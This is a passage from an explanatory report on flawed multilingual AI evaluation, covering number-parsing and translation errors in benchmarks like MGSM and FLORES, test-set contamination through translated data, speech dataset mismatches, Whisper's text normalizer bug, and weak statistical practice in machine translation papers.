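Each problem is worth 0.4 points. In French, GPT-5 gained 25 problems when the numbers were read properly, 20 when the questions were corrected, and 46 with both changes. Correcting the questions also raised its English score to 99.6%. The gap between English and French was 7.6 points with the numbers read properly, 11.6 with the questions corrected, and 1.2, or three problems, with both.

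The number fault affected comparisons between models as well as between languages. Under the old script, DeepSeek V3 led GPT-5 by 11.2 points in French. Reading numbers correctly left DeepSeek V3's French score unchanged but raised GPT-5's, which cut the lead to 1.2 points. Nearly all of the original lead had come from how the two models write numbers. German also uses a dot for thousands, but the correction changed no German scores, so the models must have been writing German answers in a form the old script could handle.

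### Bengali numerals

Bengali has its own digits, and ১৮ means 18. Models sometimes answered in these digits, and the scoring script marked those answers wrong. Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters did this so often that it scored only 45.2% in Bengali. Converting the Bengali digits to the digits 0–9 raised its score to 86.4%, and correcting the questions as well raised it to 91.2%. Correcting the questions alone gave a score of 44.0%.

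The smaller Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, originally scored 74.0% in Bengali, so it seemed far better than the larger model. After both repairs, it was 5.6 points behind. A developer using the original table to choose a model for Bengali schools would have picked the weaker one.

The two repairs also interact. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in Bengali, digit conversion added 1.2 points on the old questions but 7.2 on the corrected ones, perhaps because the new translations led the model to answer in Bengali digits more often. With the corrected questions and the old scoring script, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still score eight points lower in Bengali than in English.

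### Who repaired the questions

Peter and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate any translated question that most of the strong models failed, rather than having people check every translation. Gemini also checked that the new version kept all the facts. The team then tested whether models could solve it. If they still failed, the team repeated the process or rewrote the English question.

The team changed 22 of the 250 English questions. One said that Adrien's salary was $40,000, 30% higher than Lylah's, and asked for their combined salary after both got a 40% raise. The reference answer was $95,200, which is right only if Lylah's salary was 30% lower than Adrien's, or $28,000. The correct answer to the question as written is about $99,077, so a model that answered $95,200 had misread the question, guessed what its writer meant, or seen the answer before. Other questions were ambiguous.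 For example, if a traveller who collects shirts has taken four holidays a year since the age of 23 and is now 34, the answer depends on whether both end years count.

This procedure looks for faults only where models fail, so it tends to push scores up. A mistranslation that leaves the answer intact stays in the test. In one German problem, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", but most models worked out what it meant, so the team found the error only by reading. A question that is hard in Telugu for legitimate reasons, however, might get a simpler wording. Gemini classified most of the changes as making a question clearer or more precise, and a smaller group as correcting wrong values. Clearer questions are easier to solve, and the team accepts that the rewording may have changed the difficulty of the English.

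Still, the repairs did not close every gap. OpenAI's smaller open model, GPT OSS 20B, solved 75.6% of the original problems in Swahili and 97.6% in English. After both repairs it solved 81.2% and 99.6%, so the gap narrowed only from 22 points to 18.4. If the repairs had merely made the questions easy, the gap should have shrunk much more. On the faulty test, GPT-5 in French and GPT OSS in Swahili had gaps of similar size, but only the Swahili gap reflected a real weakness.

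The corrected test is too easy to show much difference between languages for the strongest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores between 98.8% and 100% in all 11 languages, and a harder test might still show differences. Models have probably also seen some of the English problems during training, which would widen the apparent gap between English and the other languages.

### Credit for closing a gap that was never there

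Researchers have spent years trying to close the MGSM gap, for example by having a model translate the question into English or reason in English. Such a method could gain up to 10 points for GPT-5 in French just because the model would write "2,000" instead of "2.000". Researchers could then mistake the gain for better mathematics in French, even though the model had already been solving the same problems. Peter and colleagues do not show that any published method benefited in this way. Testing this would require rerunning those methods with the corrected questions and number parsing.

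The same doubt applies to machine-translated tests, which are much more common than professionally translated ones because they cost so little. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines a set of English tests that the translation service DeepL translated into 20 EU languages. In a Danish science question, "shorter distance" had become "shorter time", and in a Slovene mathematics problem, feet had become metres.

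The researchers used GPT-5.2 and several other systems to mark translation errors, then compared how eight language models did on the same items in English and in translation. Their main calculation adjusted for differences between languages, tests and models, faults already in the English, and whether the model had solved the English version. Models were 6–8 points less likely to answer an item correctly if it had at least one translation error. GPT-5.2 found errors in 63% of the cases, and the estimated loss per faulty item based on its markings was 6.8 points. This implies that translation errors lower the overall score by about 0.63 × 6.8 = 4.3 points.

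This is a correlation, and items that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer. The error marks are also imprecise. On 225 items, GPT-5.2's marks agreed only moderately with those of professional translators (0.55, where 1 is complete agreement), with only one translator per language. The losses still appeared whichever system marked the errors, but with xCOMET, a metric that locates translation errors, the main estimate was smaller and its margin of error reached zero.

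Thellmann and colleagues also calculated how the models would rank if the translations had no errors, and the order barely changed. But their formula gives every model the same penalty for a translation error, so the order could hardly have changed. Results on MGSM offer some independent support for a stable ranking. Once the script read numbers properly, correcting the French questions added 7.6 to 8.8 points to the score of each of the four models in the table above. Wrong questions seem to lower strong models' scores about equally, whereas faulty number reading can lower one model's score and not another's.

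### Faults that help the system

Wrong references can also overstate results. The Open Language Data Initiative, the volunteer group that now maintains FLORES+, accepts corrections from speakers, and in 2025 one team revised the set for Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian. According to Dale, Burchell and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task*, the revision affected two thirds of the sentences and removed English-sounding phrases and word-by-word translations. The new version is harder for systems that translate from English. These systems tend to follow the English too closely, so their output matched the old, stilted references and their scores were too high.

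FLORES+ therefore changes over time, so scores on it need a version number. The same system could score lower in Norwegian in a later paper because the test had been improved.

Translation can also give away the answer. An example is the question "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because the ___ was too big", with "trophy" and "suitcase" as the options. In English, a model needs to know something about objects and containers to answer it. In French, "too big" is "trop grand" for a masculine noun like "trophée" and "trop grande" for a feminine noun like "valise", so the adjective's ending reveals the answer. A model could therefore score higher in French than in English without reasoning any better. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes such clues in benchmarks translated into languages with gendered adjectives, and notes that a wrong ending can also steer a model to the wrong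 option.

### Mismatched labels and scripts in speech data

Speech recognition tests can have faulty references even when every transcriber has done a good job. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge*, describe what they found when they prepared a competition that tested speech recognition in 149 languages, along with 93 accents and dialects. They combined data from earlier editions of the same benchmark and had to repair or drop several parts:

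- **Serbian:** the transcripts from FLEURS were in Latin letters and those from Common Voice were in Cyrillic.
- **Norwegian:** some sources did not record which of the two written standards they used, and neither standard corresponds clearly to particular spoken dialects. The team removed Norwegian altogether.
- **Tagalog and Filipino:** the sources did not clearly separate them, so the team merged them.
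- **Malay and Odia:** different sources used different language codes for the same language.

A system trained on Serbian from Common Voice and tested on FLEURS recordings would write Cyrillic, and nearly every character would count as wrong, as in the Garrusi Kurdish case. The code mismatch matters because systems in the competition also had to name the language. A system that correctly identified Malay would lose the point if it answered with one code and the label used the other.

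Such faults are especially damaging in a competition about fairness between languages. One of the six ranking measures was each system's average CER in its 15 worst languages, on which the best entry beat the strongest baseline by 4.1 points. If a script mismatch inflated the error rate in one of those languages by 62 points, the average would also rise by about 4.1 points (62/15 ≈ 4.1). The system would then appear to serve speakers of that language poorly.

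Chen and colleagues do not report how much the faults had affected earlier scores. Removing Norwegian avoided a misleading score, but the competition now provides no evidence of how well the systems serve Norwegian speakers.

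## Can a system score well without the skill being tested?

A score can mislead even when the references and the scoring script are sound. The simplest cause is that the system's training data included the test, which researchers call leakage or contamination. Developers train language models on trillions of words, much of it from the web, where most benchmarks are also published. A model trained on a question and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to work it out.

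### Tests that reach the training data in translation

The usual check is to search for matching text. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) searched their training data for runs of eight tokens that also occurred in their translation tests. They counted a test item as leaked if the longest match covered more than 70% of its source text or reference translation, and about 10% of the items met this criterion.

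Searching the training data for a test's wording can't find a translation of the test. "The doctor arrived at nine" and "Le médecin est arrivé à neuf heures" have no words in common, so a developer could search for the English test, find nothing, and still have trained a model on a French version.

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, planted such a leak on purpose. They translated three English multiple-choice tests into seven languages: MMLU, with about 14,000 questions on subjects such as biology and engineering, ARC Challenge, which tests reasoning, and MathQA. They then trained two models, Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, on one test in one language at a time, with 36 passes over the data, and examined them on the original English questions. These are some of LLaMA's scores:

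| English test | No leak (%) | Leak in English (%) | Leak in French (%) | Leak in Spanish (%) | Leak in Korean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 98.0 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 68.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 60.8 | 91.6 | 74.9 | 73.3 | 46.2 |
| MathQA | 42.0 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 94.0 | 81.7 |

MathQA scores rose the most, probably because the answers are mostly numbers, which look the same in every language. The paper describes the MMLU gains as a consistent 5–10%, but LLaMA's gains range from 1.4 points with German to 16.8 with Spanish. Some ARC scores fell, which the paper attributes to poor translation.

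Detectors that look for memorized wording missed nearly all of the contamination from translated test data. One gives the model a question and measures how much of the original answer options it reproduces. On MMLU, the result was 73% for the LLaMA model trained on the English test, 10% for the untouched model and 2.4% for the model trained on the French translation, which therefore appeared less contaminated than the untouched one. Another detector flagged one of the 42 models trained on translations, fewer than the two or so expected by chance.

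Yao and colleagues did expose the leak with an easier version of the same test, in which they replaced the wrong options in each question with correct answers to other questions. Most of these have nothing to do with the question, so a model that understands it should score higher. On MMLU, the score of the original LLaMA rose from 63.8% to 90.1%, while the score of the LLaMA trained on the French version of the test fell from 79.2% to 36.5%, because that model had learned all four options as right answers. The check works less well on MathQA, where Qwen gained 5.7 points without a leak and 4.6 points with a leak in Japanese.

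Testing a model with easier answer options can also raise false alarms. Yao and colleagues list Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, as possibly contaminated on MMLU because its score rose only 1.2 points when the options were made easier. But Phi-2 had scored 23.8% on the original test, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had memorized the answers would be unlikely to score at chance, so Phi-2 more likely couldn't handle the question format.

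The experiment shows that leaking translated test questions into training can raise scores, in models of about 7–8 billion parameters that the team had deliberately overtrained. It isn't evidence that any released model has such a leak. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, got smaller gains from a gentler version. They mixed Arabic translations of the MMLU test into the training data of four models, and English scores rose each time they added more. With the whole test included, Mistral's score rose from 57.7% to 69.0% and Qwen's from 55.3% to 58.1%. A detector that looks for unusually confident word predictions did no better than chance, however much of the test was included.

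Part of these gains may come from practice with the multiple-choice format. The models with more Arabic questions also saw more multiple-choice questions in total, and Gemma scored only 22.0% without any, so it may still have been learning the format. Training another copy on Arabic translations of different questions would separate the effect of practice from that of leakage. On XQuAD, a test that supplies the passage containing the answer, the results went in different directions for different models.

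Abbas and colleagues suggest asking each question in several languages and counting how often the answers agree. Qwen gave the same answer in English, Arabic and French to 9% of questions when none of the test had leaked and to 80% when half of it had. But a model that knew the subject in all three languages would also answer consistently, and Mistral, whose test score rose most, became only slightly more consistent. High agreement is therefore a reason to look further, but agreement alone can't settle whether a test has leaked.

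In practice, a leak is more likely to spread from the English original to the translated tests. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) cites Yao and colleagues for that direction, although the main experiment in Yao's study went from translations to English. In a side experiment, LLaMA trained on the English MMLU averaged only 52% across the language versions, the second-lowest average among the languages used for the leak. French gave the highest.

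### FLORES and models that have read it

FLORES is unusually exposed to leakage because it holds the same sentences in about 200 languages. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, tested Bloomz, a multilingual model whose documentation lists FLORES as training data. Bloomz scored 40–90 BLEU on FLORES when translating into eight languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. On two other test sets, it scored close to zero when translating from English into those three languages. Comparing results with a test the model is unlikely to have seen gives about the most convincing evidence of leakage available to outsiders.

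The leak also affected scores in translation directions that the model had never been trained on. Tan and colleagues trained a Llama model on FLORES sentences between English and ten other languages until it had memorized many of them. In directions between two of the other languages, such as German to Tamil, BLEU mostly rose, by up to 16 points, but COMET, which measures how well a translation preserves meaning, fell in nearly all these directions. The team guesses that the model reproduced some references word for word and translated the remaining sentences worse than before.

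Kocyigit and colleagues measured the effect under more realistic conditions. They removed the leaked items from their tests and trained clean models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. Then they repeated the later part of the training from saved copies of the models, with WMT's 2023 test pairs mixed in. BLEU rose by up to 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller. Some of this could have been real improvement, because good translations are also good training material, so the team scored the same models on WMT's 2024 test, which the models had not seen. The gain on the leaked test was up to 26 points larger than on the new one.

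Seeing only the source sentences, or only the references, made little difference in that study. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most of what they found to memorized references. The results are compatible because Tan's Llama was trained much more intensively, and always on references paired with English sentences. Kocyigit and colleagues also found that leakage had no measurable effect in languages almost absent from the training data. Among languages with enough training text, the gain was larger where the clean model was weaker, so leakage could make a model's performance look more even across languages than it is.

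Tan and colleagues also propose changing the names in a FLORES sentence to see whether the score drops. Copied names had scored almost nothing in the FLORES+ experiment described earlier. Replacing all the names lowered Bloomz's score by 10–20 BLEU points, but it also lowered the uncontaminated Llama's by about 10. Some drop is inevitable because the references still contained the old names, so the test is hard to interpret without an uncontaminated model for comparison.

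*Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury et al., 2026) removed that problem by rewriting the references as well. The team chose 200 FLORES sentences with at least two names each and had GPT-5.5 move them to a new setting, such as Poland or Nigeria, while keeping the sentence structure. One person who knew the place and both languages checked each set. The team then ran 32 openly available models on the old and new versions, translating into English. Most models' scores changed by less than about 2 BLEU points, but Cohere's Aya Expanse dropped by 8.9 points and ByteDance's Seed-X by 9.7.

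On the original sentences, Seed-X averaged 53.2 and the next specialized translation model, Hy-MT2, averaged 47.5. On the rewritten sentences, Seed-X averaged 45.6 and Hy-MT2 45.8. The averages weight the languages slightly differently, but not enough to explain the loss of Seed-X's lead. The order of the 32 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.93 in every setting. A benchmark can therefore rank a large group of models correctly and still misstate the leader's margin.

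It is less clear whether Seed-X was trained on FLORES. It rarely produced the old names when translating the new sentences, so there is no direct sign of memorized text. On the Chinese sentences set in China, a bilingual reader counted 21 errors in Seed-X's output and 8 in the output of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, yet Seed-X had the higher BLEU score (41.9 against 38.3). Training on FLORES could produce this pattern, but so could training on text in the same style.

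Detection methods also disagree about the same test. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that earlier studies flagged all seven models they examined on FLORES. They then applied STAMP, an existing method that compares a model's results on each original item with its results on nine paraphrases, and it flagged 1.2% of the combinations of model and language. On Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, STAMP flagged 1.7%. Chance alone could produce both rates at the usual 5% significance threshold. STAMP flagged 67.9% on PAWS-X, an older test about paraphrases, and 45.5% on MGSM, the mathematics test with the French number problem.

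The low figures are weaker evidence than they look, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and it writes worse ones in small languages. A detector built this way could miss leaks where test data are scarcest. Uppadhyay and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice detector that names the test in its instructions. When they kept 100 questions identical and changed only the name, from AfriMGSM to MGSM, one model's recognition rate changed by 23 points.

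Leakage matters in speech recognition too, now that many recognizers contain a language model. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pile, a widely used training collection, contains 62% of the development and test sentences of LibriSpeech, an English audiobook benchmark, and 32% of those of the English part of Common Voice. The researchers then built recognizers around language models trained with and without the leaked books. The recognizers with the leak gave the leaked sentences higher probabilities, but their error rates changed little. On the cleaner test recordings, the leak lowered the word error rate from 3.94% to 3.50% for leaked sentences and from 3.96% to 3.61% for the others. Since both groups improved about equally, the leak itself probably contributed little. The sound limits what the language model can write,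 at least with clear English speech.

### Training on text that resembles the test

A model can also gain an advantage on a test it has never seen if its developer can copy peculiarities of the test's text. XNLI tests inference in 15 languages. For each pair of sentences, the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote the pairs in English, and professional translators translated the two sentences separately.

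Translating the two sentences of a test item separately can change the task. Models tend to predict that one sentence follows from another when the two share words, but a Spanish translator may write *coche* for "car" in one sentence and *automóvil* in the other, which removes the overlap. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) reports that a multilingual model trained on ordinary English predicted "follows" for 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% of the translated ones, although the correct share was a third in both.

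Artetxe and colleagues machine-translated the English training data into Finnish and back, which gave them the same examples in slightly reworded English. Training on these, or on the Finnish versions, raised XNLI scores in languages other than Finnish. With a small correction to the balance of answers, the method raised the best published score from 77.8% to 82.1% for systems that first translate the test into English, and from 80.1% to 82.9% for multilingual models that read it directly. The 82.9% score was the best XNLI result by any method at the time.

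To see whether the models had become better at inference, the team had native speakers write 2,490 new items in Spanish and then had these translated into English. For the multilingual model the results were:

| Test items | Trained on original English (%) | Trained on English sent through Finnish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written in English | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| The same items translated into Spanish | 85.5 | 86.5 |
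| Written in Spanish | 81.0 | 80.8 |
| The same items translated into English | 77.5 | 78.8 |

The method helps only on translated items, in either language. On a separate set of diagnostic tests, the retrained model was better at ignoring misleading word overlap (76.7% versus 67.3%) but much worse at recognizing opposites (60.6% versus 78.4%). Anyone who adopted it for Spanish customers because of its XNLI results would have seen no improvement and might have seen worse performance.

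The finding means that earlier XNLI scores had understated how well multilingual models carry over from English, because part of the gap came from the translated text. Artetxe and colleagues also question their own label, because word overlap is an artefact of the original English test, so translation could be said to repair the test by weakening that overlap. The effect was small or unclear on two question-answering tests whose translators had seen the question and its context together. The paper therefore recommends translating whole documents at once or, better, writing items in each language.

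Few benchmark builders have followed the second recommendation. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 242 datasets and found that 56% of the dataset-language pairs came from translated English and 36% from material originally written in the language.

*Cultivar* points to a related problem in translation tests. Ten models made 199 errors on Chinese sentences set in the United States and 277 on the same sentences set in China. A model translating into English only has to recover the original English form of an American name, but it has to spell out a Chinese name in Latin letters, which caused 54 of the errors. FLORES consists of sentences originally written in English, so its scores for translation into English probably overstate how well systems will translate local news. However, one person edited each version, so some of the difference in errors may come from the editor.

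### Clean test text and a messy web

Language identifiers are programs that label a text with its language, and developers use them to collect training text from the web. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, trained one at Google for 1,629 languages. Its median F1, a score that penalizes both missed sentences and false alarms, was 97.9% on held-out text. They then ran a comparable 224-language version on about 100 billion web documents and asked people to judge samples of the text it collected for 17 mostly small languages. The paper reports that the median share of sentences in the right language was 5.5%, with 5% for Oromo, 2.1% for Aymara and 1% for Zhuang.

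Much of the collapse occurs because the language a developer wants is far rarer on the web than in the test. The held-out test in the table has 1,000 sentences in each of 200 languages. Suppose that only 10,000 of 100 billion web pages are in the wanted language, and that the identifier finds 99% of them. The proportion of accepted pages that are really in that language then depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of pages in other languages that the identifier wrongly accepts.

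| Text searched | False-alarm rate | Correctly kept | Wrongly kept | Share in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | 0.01% | 990 | 20 | 98% |
| Web | 0.01% | 9,900 | 10 million | 0.1% |
| Web | 1% | 9,900 | 1 billion | 0.001% |

The identifier is equally good in the first two rows. It could wrongly accept only about one page in ten million for even half of the collected pages to be right, and no held-out test of ordinary size can measure a rate that low.

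Language identifiers also produce more false positives on web text than on clean text. Half of the sentences labeled Oromo were English and contained the word "essay" at least three times. The identifier mislabeled them because "essa" is one of the most common four-letter strings in Oromo. Much of the text labeled Chechen was Russian with a space between every letter. Most of the text labeled Uyghur was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. The identifier had learned to recognize those two languages only in Cyrillic.

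Caswell and colleagues recommend reporting the false-alarm rate, especially on English and other languages that dominate the web, and having speakers judge a sample of the collected text. The paper reports that better filters raised the median share of correct sentences to 71.2%, although the 17 languages it lists give a median of about 60%. OSCAR, a public collection sorted by a different language identifier, did better, with a median of 89% for its 30 smallest languages. But half of those 30 collections had fewer than about 40 sentences, so the more cautious identifier found very little text.

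### The same voices in training and test

If the same people record the training and test sentences on the same phones, a speech system can adapt to their voices and rooms, and its score won't carry over to a new speaker in a noisy place such as a market. The risk is greatest in small languages, where a whole dataset may come from a few volunteers.

*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) isolates the effect of training on the test speakers' voices in software that detects depression from speech. It uses one test set and two training sets of 5,117 speech segments each. One training set contains none of the test speakers. In the other, 714 segments from the test speakers replace segments from other people. Because the training sets are the same size, any difference in the score comes from including the test speakers in training.

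Speaker overlap is a particularly serious problem in depression detection because a person labelled depressed in one segment is labelled depressed in all of them, so a system can give the right label just by recognizing the voice. In speech recognition, the words still change from one recording to the next, so familiar voices should help less. The size of the effect would depend on the system and the language, and the same two-set design could measure it.

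These conditions are hard to separate when data are scarce. *Text-Only Domain Adaptation for Low-Resource Medical ASR* (2026) tests Hausa speech recognition on recordings of ten volunteers from northern Nigeria, who each read the same 25 medical sentences into their own phones in quiet rooms. The evaluation keeps each sentence out of one round of tuning, but the same ten people speak in every round. That matters less here than usual, because the method adapts the system with text and not with recordings. The 250 recordings still contain only 25 different sentences, so they are much weaker evidence than recordings of 250 different sentences would be.

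The paper reports that 9.1% of the 198 four-word sequences in the test also occur in the medical text used for adaptation, and presents this as reassuring. However, 9 of the 25 test sentences (36%) contain at least one of these shared sequences. Scoring the other 16 sentences separately would show whether the familiar phrases had helped, though with so few sentences only a large difference would be detectable.

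## Why do flawed scores spread and last in the research community?

The fault in Whisper's text cleaning was easy to find. OpenAI printed the rule in the appendix of its 2022 paper and put the code online, and a blogger explained the problem the same year. Meta and other developers later adopted the code, and it is still in circulation in 2026. Translation researchers have similarly written about the weaknesses of BLEU for two decades and still rely on it.

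### Three warnings

*Whisper's evaluated metrics are kind of wrong for a bunch of languages* describes finding the fault by running the cleaning code on a Malayalam sentence. The code should have removed only the punctuation, but it returned a string of separate consonants.

The post also criticized Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for running them. Hugging Face had organized a "sprint" in which volunteers adapted Whisper to their own languages, and a leaderboard ranked the results using OpenAI's cleaning code. The post called this leaderboard "basically curated misinformation" for the affected languages. Nobody seems to have rescored the entries to check this harsh claim, but it is plausible, since the choice of cleaning code reversed the order of two fine-tuned models in the Hindi comparison by Mudi and colleagues.

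The second warning came in 2023 from Deepgram, whose team was building a Tamil speech recognizer when OpenAI released Whisper. If accurate, OpenAI's error rate would have made Whisper the best Tamil system in the world. The team ruled out other explanations until only the text cleaning remained, then found the rule responsible in the appendix to OpenAI's paper. It checked the other languages with related scripts and reported that the fault affected all of them, more than a dozen languages with over a billion speakers. Deepgram sold a rival system, so it had a motive to look for a fault, but some of its staff also knew what a good Tamil score looked like.

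The third warning was the 2024 paper by Manohar and colleagues, who work at a university in Kerala, where most people speak Malayalam. They cite Deepgram's post but not the earlier one, and Deepgram's account doesn't mention the earlier one either. The warnings therefore reached the research literature slowly and by way of a company's website, while the code spread faster:

| Year | Teams and products that used the code | Warning |
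|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Hugging Face's fine-tuning leaderboard | Blog post |
| 2023 | AssemblyAI (Conformer-1) and Meta (Seamless) | Deepgram's post |
| 2024 | Meta (journal paper on MMS) and, by this date, Hugging Face's Transformers library | Manohar and colleagues |
| 2026 | Nvidia's multilingual tests and the Open ASR Leaderboard | Kacprzak and Fraś, on numbers |

AssemblyAI sells speech recognition, and Conformer-1 is one of its models. Seamless is a family of Meta models that translate speech and text. The Transformers library matters most for the spread because researchers around the world use it to run and test models, and those who score models with its tools also get the normalizer.

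The list shows who used the code, but not how much it affected their scores. Manohar and colleagues rescored only Whisper models, so the effect on the published figures for MMS or Seamless is unknown. Nvidia's Canary models cover mostly European languages, where losing vowel signs is not an issue. Kacprzak and Fraś object to Canary's scores because of number formats.

Some people did pass the warning on with the code. One Python package lets researchers use Whisper's cleaning routine without installing Whisper. Its documentation, reproduced in the open-source software directory ecosyste.ms under *whisper_normalizer*, opens with a caution that the basic normalizer can cause problems in Indic and other low-resource languages. The package still includes that normalizer.

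### What the code does in 2026

Debian's copy of Whisper's code still replaces every mark with a space. So does OpenAI's own version, according to Kacprzak and Fraś's description from September 2026. The evidence for Transformers is older, from a 2024 paper by Manohar and colleagues.

The Open ASR Leaderboard has its own copy. The file, which carries a copyright line from OpenAI and Hugging Face (2022), contains the same function, including the mistaken comment that it keeps diacritics. Hugging Face has improved other parts of this file. The leaderboard's version has a rule that rejoins the split letters of "a m", and similar rules for "wi fi", "e mail" and "x ray". Another step turns "b b c" into "bbc", and another merges different spellings of the same name. All of these rules are for English. (The file still deletes "mm" as a hum.)

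The leaderboard's maintainers have had little reason to repair the treatment of vowel signs, because the board includes no affected language. As of March 2026, it compared 86 systems, and its multilingual track covered German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, according to Srivastav and colleagues. Unicode has a single character for every accented letter that these languages normally use, so the function that breaks up Hindi words leaves those letters intact. One of the ranked systems, Meta's Omnilingual ASR, supports 1,676 languages, but the board tests it only on English and those five. Anyone who wants to know how it does on the others has to rely on figures from elsewhere, computed with whatever normalizer the evaluators chose.

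The file also has a second cleaning class, with "multilingual" in its name, that removes accents by default. This would merge words that sound different and mean different things:

| Language | Two words | After removing accents |
|---|---|---|
| German | schon ("already"), schön ("beautiful") | schon |
| French | pêche ("peach"), péché ("sin") | peche |
| Italian | pero ("pear tree"), però ("but") | pero |
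| Spanish | ano ("anus"), año ("year") | ano |
| Portuguese | avô ("grandfather"), avó ("grandmother") | avo |

The script that scores each track chooses the class and can switch this option off, so the default alone does not prove that the board's published figures ignore accents. If they do, the effect is probably much smaller than in Hindi, because the words stay whole and few pairs of words differ only by an accent. But even a small effect could reverse the order of the two best open models on the multilingual track, Mistral's Voxtral and Cohere's Transcribe, which had average error rates of 3.70% and 3.83%.

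Both classes remove vowel signs, so neither is safe for Indian languages. Srivastav and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they planned to add more languages and that their leaderboard served as a reference for Russian and Arabic ones. If they added Hindi or Tamil without changing the code, the leaderboard would publish overstated results, as OpenAI did in 2022.

### What translation papers report

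Machine translation shows that a weak practice can last a long time even when it is widely known. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino reviewed 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020, each comparing at least two translation systems. They recorded which metrics each paper used, whether it tested for statistical significance, and whether it copied scores for competing systems from earlier papers.

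BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the translation papers, and 74.3% used it without any other automatic score or human judgement. In 2019 and 2020, the share using BLEU alone was 82.1%. Researchers had proposed at least 108 alternative metrics in that decade, usually with evidence that they agreed better with human judgement than BLEU did, but 89% of these never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences other than the one that introduced them.

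Researchers who rely on BLEU alone can pick the wrong winner. At WMT's 2020 competition, NiuTrans had the highest BLEU score among Japanese-to-English systems, with 26.6 against 25.5 for Tohoku-AIP-NTT. But Tohoku-AIP-NTT ranked first with human judges and on the character-based score chrF. A significance test on BLEU would not have helped, since NiuTrans's lead was statistically significant. Such a test only checks whether a gap in scores could be chance, and BLEU didn't measure what the judges cared about.

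Papers also compared their own systems with scores copied from earlier papers. This practice was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers did it by 2019–2020. Such scores are often not comparable. Marie, Fujita and Rubino took one Chinese-to-English output with a BLEU score of 36.6 and applied common clean-up steps to both the output and the reference, which raised the score to 39.5. A researcher who used those steps and copied the 36.6 from an earlier paper could report a gain of 2.9 points for the same translations.

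The systems often differed in their training data as well. In 2019–2020, 38.5% of papers credited a method with an improvement even though the systems they compared used different data or prepared it differently. Even routine data preparation can change scores. In one experiment, removing training sentences of more than 60 tokens instead of more than 120 lowered English-to-German BLEU from 30.9 to 26.6.

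A copied score also rules out a significance test, which requires the other system's translations, not just its score. The share of papers that tested significance peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Most authors judged by the size of the score gap, which can be very misleading. In one experiment, researchers replaced only the last sentence of a Japanese-to-English output with a single token repeated 10,000 times, and BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7. Most readers would take that gap as proof of a much worse system, but the significance test found no reliable difference between the outputs.

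In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) had four problems at once: they used only BLEU, copied scores without using the standard tool sacreBLEU, compared systems trained on different data, and ran no significance test.

### After 2020

A later count suggests that some of this has changed. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024) examined 345 translation papers from the ACL and EMNLP conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU appeared in 341 of them, again 98.8%, and COMET, the best known of the newer metrics, appeared in 10.4%. The paper doesn't report how many used BLEU alone, but its counts for the other metrics are low enough that more than half must have used no other automatic score.

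Significance testing remained uncommon. The team found at least 40 papers, about 12% of all 345, that tested their BLEU scores for significance. Because this is a minimum, it can't be compared directly with the yearly figures in the earlier survey.

The clearest improvement is in the use of Post's sacreBLEU, which Marie, Fujita and Rubino had found was far from widely adopted by 2020. In the later sample, 183 papers (53%) referred to it. But few authors explained their settings, and only ten stated how they had combined sentence scores into one figure. For most of the others, the team had to infer the method from the cited program's default.

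The main experiment in the same paper needs more caution. Cavalin and colleagues argue that BLEU should be an average of sentence scores, because ordinary BLEU, which pools the counts over the whole test set, barely agreed with human ratings in their data. As a check, they drew 1,000 random samples from each test set, calculated pooled BLEU for each, and averaged the results. This average should nearly equal the ordinary pooled score, but across 492 sets of translations the two had means of 0.43 and 0.29 and a correlation of only 0.53. They also noticed that pooled BLEU on a whole test set behaved like BLEU on a single sentence.

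The most likely explanation is a scoring mistake, such as passing the references to sacreBLEU in the wrong format, so that it compared only one sentence per system. If so, a paper that urges researchers to score translations better has an evaluation error in its central result. Its count of 345 papers does not depend on that experiment.

### First place on average

Oh used three tests to check how meaningful it is for a system to rank first by average score. Each test starts from the difference between two systems' scores on each dataset, which is positive when the system with the better average does better.

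- **Effect size:** the mean gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps. It should be above 0.2, which statisticians conventionally call a small effect.
- **Win rate:** the share of datasets on which the system with the better average does better. It should be above 60%.
- **Breakdown point:** the smallest share of datasets whose removal would wipe out the lead. It should be above 20%.

Oh ran the tests on 1,702 pairs of top systems from ten public rankings. In about 52% of the pairs, the system with the better average failed at least one test. The rankings are not all independent, because three come from one benchmark for tabular data and two are the same forecasting results under different error measures. If each project counts once, the average failure rate is about 50%.

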